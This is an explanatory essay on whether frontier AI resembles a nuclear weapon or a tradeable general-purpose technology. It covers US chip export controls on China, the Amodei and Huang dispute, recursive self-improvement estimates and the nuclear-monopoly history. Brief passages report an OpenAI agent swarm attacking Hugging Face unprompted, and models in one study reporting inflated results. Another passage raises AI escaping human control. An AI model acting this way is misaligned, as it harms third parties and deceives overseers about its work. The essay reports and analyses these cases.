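# Is AI a Strategic Weapon or an Export Good? The Nuclear Comparison and the Trade View

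## What is the dispute about?

Frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, runs on specialised chips, and the leading maker of those chips is the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which of these chips can be exported to China. Governments and companies disagree about whether this is wise and, more fundamentally, about AI's role in world politics. Some hold that AI changes the balance of power as nuclear weapons did, so whoever has it should keep it from rivals. Others hold that it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads through most of an economy and improves over decades, and that the country that makes it gains by selling it widely.

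In January 2026 the dispute centered on Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models that is powerful but not the company's best. The Trump administration had agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO says NVIDIA is essentially selling nukes to North Korea* includes the rest of the comparison, in which the seller boasts that Boeing made the casings, and Amodei's reason for objecting, which was that the chips could speed up China's military AI. A month earlier AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a commentary against the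 sales, had quoted the opposing view from Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI: "Winning the AI race = market share."

In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's line to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy." Patel then argued more narrowly that computing power is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which the United States still does not want to send abroad. Huang called that a lousy analogy. "We're not enriched uranium," he said when Patel came back to it. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he gave students at Stanford a different reason. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family,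 "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

The dispute is about data-centre processors that companies buy by the thousand. Nobody had claimed that a graphics card in a student's computer is a weapon, so his Stanford answer is the weaker one. His answer to Patel matters more because it addresses whether refusing to sell achieves anything, a question about Chinese factories that evidence can help answer.

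Both men have a financial interest in the dispute. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), so Amodei was attacking one of his own backers. Huang complained to Patel that American policy makes one layer of the AI industry lose a market so that another layer can benefit. His complaint is self-interested, but the layers are different businesses, and a policy can help one at the expense of another.

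### From the chip to the answer

Chips are the bottom layer of the AI stack. They supply compute, the processing power that AI models need. A data centre houses thousands of chips and provides electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. A developer uses a data centre to train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through the chips and gradually adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output is good. Those numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a very large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own chips or alter it by training it further. The top layer is the applications people use, such as chatbots and coding tools. Huang adds energy as a layer below the chips and calls the stack a "five-layer cake".

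A company can export at any of these layers. What it still controls afterwards varies a great deal.

| What crosses the border | What the buyer can do with it | What the seller can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A chip | Train or run any model, resell the chip, rent it out | Very little |
| A rented hour of computing | Use chips that stay in the seller's data centre | Check who the customer is, watch for very large training runs, cut off access |
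| A download of model weights | Run the model privately and retrain it, safeguards included | Nothing, once the file has gone |
| An answer from a model | Use the text or code it receives | Refuse requests, close the account |

A country can export AI chips without exporting the models that run on them. According to AI Frontiers, 100 of 103 models that Chinese developers produced in 2024 were trained on American hardware. The reverse also happens, since Western companies download Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and run it on American chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tries to avoid this separation by promoting the "full" stack, a single package of hardware, models and applications. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the executive order that followed, has admitted that the United States could help pay for data centres abroad that end up running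 Chinese models.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a good, software or technology to a foreign country or person. The government lists the items, usually by technical specification, and the destinations for which they need a licence. An exporter applies, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. The outcome depends heavily on standing policy, which may require officials either to refuse unless there is a special reason to approve or to weigh each case.

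The H200 is a good example because the policy on it changed while the chip did not. In January 2026 the United States began to review export applications for it individually, subject to security conditions. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The interim chief executive did not explain why. An export licence does not oblige the company to sell or the other government to let the goods in. The first H200s reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under China's own case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

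The usual tools of trade policy work differently from export controls. A tariff is a tax on imports, and anyone who pays it can have the goods. A subsidy is public money that makes a product cheaper to produce or buy, and a government loan for a data centre abroad can work as one. In a trade agreement, governments promise each other access to their markets. Under an export control, a government decides whether to permit a sale based on who the buyer is and what they might do. The deal to sell H200 chips to China blurred this distinction, since the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A government that considered the chips comparable to nuclear warheads would presumably not allow their sale in return for a tariff.

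Controls on goods also do not cover remote access. A Chinese company can rent time on American chips in Malaysia without importing any. AI Frontiers reports that ByteDance and Alibaba were doing this on a large scale in South-East Asia at the end of 2025.

### What each view predicts

The strategic-weapon view is that frontier AI changes the balance of power as nuclear weapons did, and that governments should restrict its spread. The trade view is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that export promotion and trade policy are the best way to manage its spread to users in other countries. The two views lead to different predictions.

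Much of the dispute is about how much a lead in AI matters. If AI will soon be able to find the holes in a rival's software faster than the rival can patch them, or to design new weapons, then being a year or two ahead might give a state a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on the others. In that case, even a short delay to a competitor is worth sacrifices. On the trade view, AI takes decades to spread through factories, offices and armies, so the country that gains most is the one that uses it most widely, and being first with a given model matters little. For *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) conducted dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics and found that supporters of controls and supporters of exports often differed in their beliefs about this timing.

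The two views predict different effects from denying a country the best chips. On the strategic-weapon view, the country will have fewer and worse chips for years, and its models will suffer. On the trade view, denial will give the country's own chipmakers a protected market. The internet-policy scholar Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that American controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears. Both predictions could come true, with some years of scarcity followed by the rise of a strong competitor. The case for denial would then depend on whether the years of scarcity are the ones that matter. Patel made roughly this point to Huang, referring to "these few critical years", and Huang replied, "What is the critical year you're talking about?"

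Patel argued that no level of chip sales is harmless, because any extra compute lets a rival train a better model or run more copies of it. Huang argued that each sale keeps foreign developers working with American technology, which they will find hard to leave. Patel then pointed to an apparent contradiction, asking why China wants Nvidia's chips if it can do the same thing without them. Huang replied that the chips are better, and that without a better choice "you'll take the only choice you have". His answer is coherent, but it implies that the chips add something to what China has. Huang accepted this, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks the benefit to American industry outweighs the downside.

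Both men qualified their positions. Patel granted that a chip "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang agreed that it would be bad if a Chinese company were first to develop a model that could find the vulnerabilities in American software, even if the model ran on Nvidia hardware. In a statement to Congress in December 2026, he accepted that national security requires some boundaries on chip sales, ABC News reports. Much of the practical argument is therefore about where to set limits, since both sides accept some.

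### Three American strategies

Winter-Levy's paper sorts American opinion into three strategies, which is one sign that the positions are not simply two.

The strategy of control would keep the most advanced AI inside a small group of allies. The group would include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Its supporters, many of them in national security, want to require licences for chips, large computing clusters and the weights of frontier models. They worry that a Gulf state hosting a data centre could more easily steal weights, or might seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. Some also argue on safety grounds that a race among four or five powers would leave less room for careful testing than a race between two.

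Supporters of the diffusion strategy want American technology to reach foreign markets as fast as possible, before Chinese suppliers entrench themselves. Most are either businesses or analysts who expect AI to develop gradually. Some accept limited controls on hardware, but almost all reject controls on software.

Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would sell AI technology abroad in exchange for concessions. In the narrow version, Washington would ask for security commitments from buyers, who would guard model weights against theft, report accidents and keep a register of where the chips are. In the broad version, it would ask for whatever it wants, such as a vote at the United Nations or a break with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Winter-Levy calls this strategy a middle ground, though it works only if claims from both sides of the dispute are true. The buyer must have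 no good alternative, or a threat to withhold the technology won't work, and the seller must gain enough from the sale to want it. Washington could also easily misjudge how much to ask for. The buyer may turn to China if the demands are too high, and if they are too low, Washington gives up a major technology for minor favours.

The paper is mostly about countries between ally and rival, especially the Gulf states, and it assumed that Washington was trying hard to hold China back. A year later, the White House approved sales of the H200 chip to Chinese buyers, and the dispute over exports now included the main rival. Someone can consistently support selling freely to India and oppose all sales to China, which is one reason the labels "hawk" and "free trader" don't describe people's positions well.

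### When is a good strategic?

Everyone in this dispute calls AI strategic, and the word does a lot of work for something so vague. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a test. They multiply three things:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry between nations

Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect that firms, or separate branches of the armed forces, don't consider when they decide what to buy and build. Rivalry (which they call "nationalization") is how much that effect helps one nation relative to its rivals. The factors are multiplied, so if any one is zero, the product is zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but almost any state can make or buy them, so they don't qualify as strategic. Basic science has large externalities, but its benefits spread to everyone, so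 it doesn't qualify either.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways the externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, high barriers to entry let an industry's early leaders keep their position, as with aircraft engines. Under the infrastructure logic, a technology raises productivity across the economy, but its inventors capture only a fraction of the gain, as with railways. Under the dependency logic, a country relies on a few suppliers who might cut it off.

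Oil meets all of these criteria. A few large companies dominated the industry, oil upgraded whole economies and navies, and an enemy could cut off the supply. Before the Second World War, Japan got 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and the 1941 embargo devastated its forces. Wheat is at least as important because it is a food, but it scores zero on externality. Many countries grow it, and a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another.

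An AI chip looks much more like oil. Few firms can afford to develop advanced chips, a small group of factories makes them, and the gains spread to every industry that uses computing. But the formula does not account for the fact that oil is used up, while a chip keeps working for years. An oil embargo therefore hurts as soon as stocks run down, while a chip embargo hurts only as the buyer comes to need more chips or better ones.

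Passing the test does not settle what to do, because the logics can support opposite policies. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking equipment, where American firms had about half the world market. Withholding it from China exploits China's dependency. But firms in this industry also need scale and accumulated experience to compete, so the lost sales might go to Japanese and European competitors and strengthen them. Ding and Dafoe described this conflict two years before the 2022 export controls, and it covers most of what Amodei and Huang disagree about. They thought dependency was getting too much of the attention and that the infrastructure logic was the most central to AI.

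They also remark in a footnote that nuclear weapons themselves may score low, because states already attend to them so closely that the market and the armed forces can overlook little. Being strategic in this sense is therefore different from being like a bomb, and is not by itself a reason for restriction. Railways were strategic in the nineteenth century, and states with too few of them needed to build more.

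## Why might frontier AI change the balance of power as nuclear weapons did?

A good can be strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense without resembling a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear comparison needs a separate argument for how a slight lead in AI would let one state impose its will on another. The usual argument has four steps.

1. AI supplies skilled labour for research, intelligence and cyber operations. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. This is already happening, although the quality of the work varies a lot.
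2. Some of that labour goes into building the next model, so AI speeds up its own development. This is happening too, but researchers disagree about how much difference it makes.
3. A small lead therefore grows, because whoever has the best model also has the best tool for making a better one. This is a forecast.
4. The leader turns its AI into military superiority before rivals can respond. This is also a forecast, and it has the least evidence behind it.

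The claim about labour is the easiest to accept. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. He told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that military uses would probably include controlling drone swarms and analysing intelligence.

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build the next generation of AI, and it is a matter of degree. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note on American technology controls, says that frontier labs have for years used AI for ordinary jobs such as optimising chip operations, but that models cannot yet build their successors without people. It treats as fundamental the question of whether models that could do so would give the front-runner a decisive lead or the effects would arrive gradually.

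### Amodei's case

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest current statement of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that mainly argues for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

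Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead and avoided a safety disaster, he writes, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)" (quoted in Bauschard's critical reply, *The Race to What?*, 2026).

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, and he wants Washington to keep its export controls while it seeks safety cooperation with Beijing. Rhodium Group points out that the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows as well, which makes his proposal an argument for very strict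 export controls.

An Anthropic paper on the AI rivalry with China in 2028 says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese labs are not far behind on models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* reports the paper's view that a lead of about six months would be enormously advantageous. That figure is realistic, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, which anyone may download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier.

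### What happens to a six-month lead?

A simple equation shows what the argument needs. Let A be the capability of a developer's AI, and suppose that it improves according to

dA/dt = kA^(1+r)

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how that pace changes as the AI gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^r. If r is zero, capability grows at a constant rate, like money at compound interest. If r is positive, growth speeds up as the AI improves. If r is negative, growth slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the AI's ability to find them.

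The table compares two hypothetical rivals who follow the same equation, with one six months behind the other. The follower starts at A = 1, and k is 0.69 a year, so capability doubles annually when r is zero. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Value of r | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
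| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.85 | 5.28 |

If r is below zero, the follower catches up in relative terms. If r is zero, the ratio between them stays constant. If r is above zero, the leader pulls away, and the equation's solution, A = (1 − rkt)^(−1/r), becomes infinite after a finite time, which for r = 0.5 is about 2.9 years after A = 1. In reality, a limit that the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would constrain growth before then.

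But in every row of the table, the follower stays exactly six months behind, even when r is 0.5. Advocates of the race often miss this. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says the United States could close a Cold War missile gap by building faster, whereas a country that falls behind in AI may find it "impossible" ever to catch up. If r is positive, he is right about the ratio. But six months later the follower still has everything the leader had, so a growing lead is not decisive unless the leader uses that time to stop the follower.

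The equation also treats the rivals as independent and equally equipped. But a follower can shorten the delay by stealing or copying the leader's work, and a leader with more chips can run more experiments, which raises its k. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab's roughly 3.5-to-1 compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If that carried over to k, the ratio between the two would grow by about 87% a year even with r at zero. A state could therefore have good reason to deny its rival chips even if it doesn't believe in a runaway process.

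### What is known about r

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt so far to estimate the strength of the feedback. They study algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given capability. They try to estimate the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with compute and human effort held fixed. This elasticity equals 1 + r in the equation above, so the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is an elasticity of one.

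Past discoveries affect new ones in two ways. The first is direct, and in most industries its elasticity is well below one because ideas get harder to find. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable, which lets it make more discoveries. For the total elasticity to reach one, the second effect has to make up the shortfall in the first.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would be large enough if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI capability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. On this evidence r is still below zero, though they find the feedback has been getting stronger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives one reason why r might be lower than such estimates suggest. Some new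 algorithms help only in very large training runs, so developers with a fixed amount of compute would benefit less from them. He thinks the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure progress, and asks them to publish the relevant data.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI as a researcher directly in *TasteVal*, which measured how well models choose experiments. To separate this from programming skill, they had the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100. The eight tasks covered AI research work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each task as their standard.

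The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has not sped up in the same way, and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

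Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model grade 540 of the models' submissions for novelty. It found no newly invented component in any of them, but the experts' submissions contained none either. A more serious limitation is that every task came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

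In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the TasteVal trend would make progress self-sustaining across most of the plausible range of assumptions if AI directed every experiment and the lab spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would hold only in the upper half of that range, and it would not hold at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations.

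AI models do less well when tested on whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Allowing for running time, the better model achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and both models reported inflated results. A team at Princeton gave an AI system six days to work on the questions behind two research papers. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from Nature Portfolio. The system ran hundreds of experiments without trouble but settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when its method failed.

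The models also have trouble judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments, and did not show that their top-ranked experiments were better than the ones they had written down first.

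So AI in late 2026 is very good at improving something when a person has chosen the problem and supplied a score, but much worse at choosing the problem. Nobody knows whether the first skill alone can raise r above zero. The trend at least favours Amodei. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the evaluation group METR, describes capabilities that are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a sceptic, Giansiracusa, who grants that AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but sees no sign of a game changer, and says things may or may not speed up.

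### The cryptography findings

The best evidence that a lead in AI can become a lead in something governments fight over comes from cryptography. On 2 December 2026, three American federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

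Officials described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for American codebreaking, wrote of "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

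*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of breaking encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Two days after the article, the NSA disputed reports of a request to pause and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The discoveries are therefore much better established than the pause.

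In November, Anthropic had also published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to that work.

Such a weakness would interest an intelligence agency because a state that found it and kept quiet could perhaps read its rivals' messages until they changed their systems, which takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to change theirs and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even a six-month lead could be valuable, because defenders need longer than that to respond.

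On the other hand, two competing companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a secret of this kind may not stay exclusive for long. Organisations can also defend themselves by moving to the new standards. And although reading another government's mail is valuable, it gives a state much less power than being able to dictate to that government.

### Slow adoption and the meaning of a lead

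The best-known case against expecting sudden change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption happens only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in development but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, and they expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

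Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) provide some support for this in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded models on everyday work from their own research organisation, such as making graphics and planning projects. The top two models scored 65% on average against the standard expected of staff. Hong and colleagues also say that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of tests on which it beats people.

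AI may give a country a decisive advantage without first changing its economy. A few dozen specialists can use a codebreaking tool, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument about slow adoption does not settle the question. It applies much better to drone swarms than to codebreaking, because drone swarms need factories, trained units and new tactics, and armies tend to reorganise slowly.

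Bauschard makes the same point about Amodei's drones. Someone has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, make the parts and move the finished weapons to the fighting, and a better model does not directly do any of this. He also asks what the leader is supposed to lead in, since one country could have the best model while another uses AI in more factories and vehicles. In his view, a lead matters when it is a specific gap in capability that the other side cannot counter, such as a system for attacking military networks that the victim's own systems can neither detect nor recover from.

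A defender of Amodei can accept this and say that such a gap would open first in cyber operations. Parrack offers another answer, arguing that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the country with more compute could run more copies, as extra workers in the economy or defenders against cyberattacks. This is a better argument than the one about drones, but it makes the quantity of chips decisive and the six-month lead in models much less important.

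Bauschard's hardest question for Amodei is why a state would still control the AI it built if that AI were powerful enough to make factories, alliances and geography irrelevant. Amodei's essay imagines China using AI to dominate democracies, but it also warns that AI may escape human control. The more decisive AI is assumed to be, the harder it is to assume that it will obey the state using it as a weapon. Amodei's answer is to use the lead over China to allow more time for safety work, which makes sense only if the lead is real and Washington knows roughly how large it is.

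Governments have often misjudged the balance of power. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares the present alarm to the late 1950s, when many Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. He argues that people who think slower American development would let China win have misread Beijing's capabilities.

### What the nuclear monopoly achieved

Only the United States had atomic bombs from August 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Those four years offer one reasonably clean historical test of whether sole possession of a revolutionary weapon lets a state impose its will.

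Japan surrendered soon after the atomic bombings, although historians still argue about how much this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war that same week. After that, the bomb gained the United States little in its dealings with the Soviet Union. In September 1945, James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating about Eastern Europe. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, teased him by asking whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. The Soviet Union went on to reject the American plan for international control of atomic energy and to consolidate its control of Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia, where the communists seized power in February 1948.

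David Holloway (1994) concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the American nuclear monopoly had two opposite effects. It probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he did not want a war. It also made him less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened. Both effects appeared in the Berlin crisis. Stalin blockaded the western half of the city in June 1948 despite the monopoly, and kept the blockade up for almost eleven months, even after President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. The bomb may have helped to prevent a war over Berlin, but the blockade failed because so many cargo flights got through.

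One explanation is that the United States had a monopoly but hardly any bombs. In *The Origins of Overkill*, David Alan Rosenberg (1983) counts nine in the stockpile in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948. None was kept assembled, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. The bombers sent to Britain could not carry them. A fair objection, then, is that the monopoly never tested the effect of a decisive advantage, because the United States did not yet have one. That is also a problem for the AI argument, because the United States had the most powerful weapon yet made and a four-year lead, and it spent most of that time turning the invention into a usable force.

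Larger studies suggest that numbers were not the only obstacle. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, examined more than 200 demands that states had backed with military threats and found that nuclear powers were no more likely than others to succeed. They argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attack but poor for taking things from other countries, since few disputes are worth the consequences of using them and the target knows it. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. The results may differ partly because a state can prevail in a crisis by defending what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change.

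The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. On 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, helped by designs its spies had taken from the American programme. A government that planned to use its lead in AI before losing it would need a much better estimate of how long the lead would last.

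AI could still be a better tool of coercion than the bomb, because a state can use it on a small scale. Nobody believed that Truman would destroy Moscow over the composition of the Romanian government. Shutting down a port's computers for a week is a more believable threat, and a state can read a rival's messages without making any threat. But cyber weapons and broken codes work best when the target does not know about them. Byrnes could allude to the bomb in London without losing anything, but a government that boasted of a secret way into its rival's networks would prompt the rival to look for it.

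## Which features of nuclear technology does AI share?

Whether a government can keep a technology from spreading depends on how people make, copy and use it, so the years of the American nuclear monopoly are little help in judging whether a government can do this with AI. AI resembles nuclear technology in some of these respects and differs in others.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | Which view gains |
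|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | One overriding strategic use | Thousands of uses, most of them civilian | Trade view |
| Essential input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Strategic-weapon view, while few firms can make them |
| Threshold | One crude bomb transforms a state's position | Value rises by degrees, perhaps with a jump later | Disputed |
| Detection | Radiation and test explosions | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | Trade view |
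| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | A copy of the weights costs almost nothing | Trade view, once the weights are out |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private firms | Trade view |

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can still be useful where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Counting similarities is therefore little help in judging whether a nuclear policy would suit AI. The success of chip controls, for instance, depends heavily on whether rivals can get chips elsewhere and hardly at all on AI's lack of explosive power.

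The main text against the comparison is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it needs no input that governments can withhold the way they withhold enriched uranium, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) also concludes that the differences matter more than the similarities, while *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) finds more worth borrowing from nuclear policy.

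### Thousands of uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI, by contrast, will mostly be used in commercial products and in military work such as decision support, which involves no weapon. They accept that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that a larger supply of physics PhDs would help too, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a physicist takes decades to raise and train and can work in only one place at a time, while a single model can help thousands of people at once.

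Klyman and Piliero have a better argument about AI's generality. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can look for those two activities. AI has no comparable step that separates peaceful from harmful uses, and the system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

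The line between civilian and military uranium depends more on politics than the enrichment percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for a typical power reactor contains 3% to 5%, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. But most of the effort goes into the early stages, so producing fuel at 4.5% already takes roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90%. The line holds because inspectors can measure the enrichment level and governments have agreed on what the levels mean.

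The closest equivalent in AI is the number of calculations used to train a model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 10²⁶ operations had emerged as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. This figure measures how much computation went into a model but doesn't indicate the model's purpose. It also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

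On the whole, AI's generality favours the trade view, because restricting AI also hurts hospitals and software companies. The damage need not spread to computing in general, though. In another paper, Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Someone who wants to weaken a rival may also see generality as a reason to deny it AI, since the rival then loses something in every industry.

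Commentators who disagree about the right historical parallel for AI are often comparing different things. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, prefers industrialisation to the bomb because AI has so many applications. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers nuclear weapons to electrification, pointing to the brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions of the early nuclear years. Both could be right, since Patel is describing the technology and Chakravorti how people behave around it.

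### Why governments can withhold bomb material

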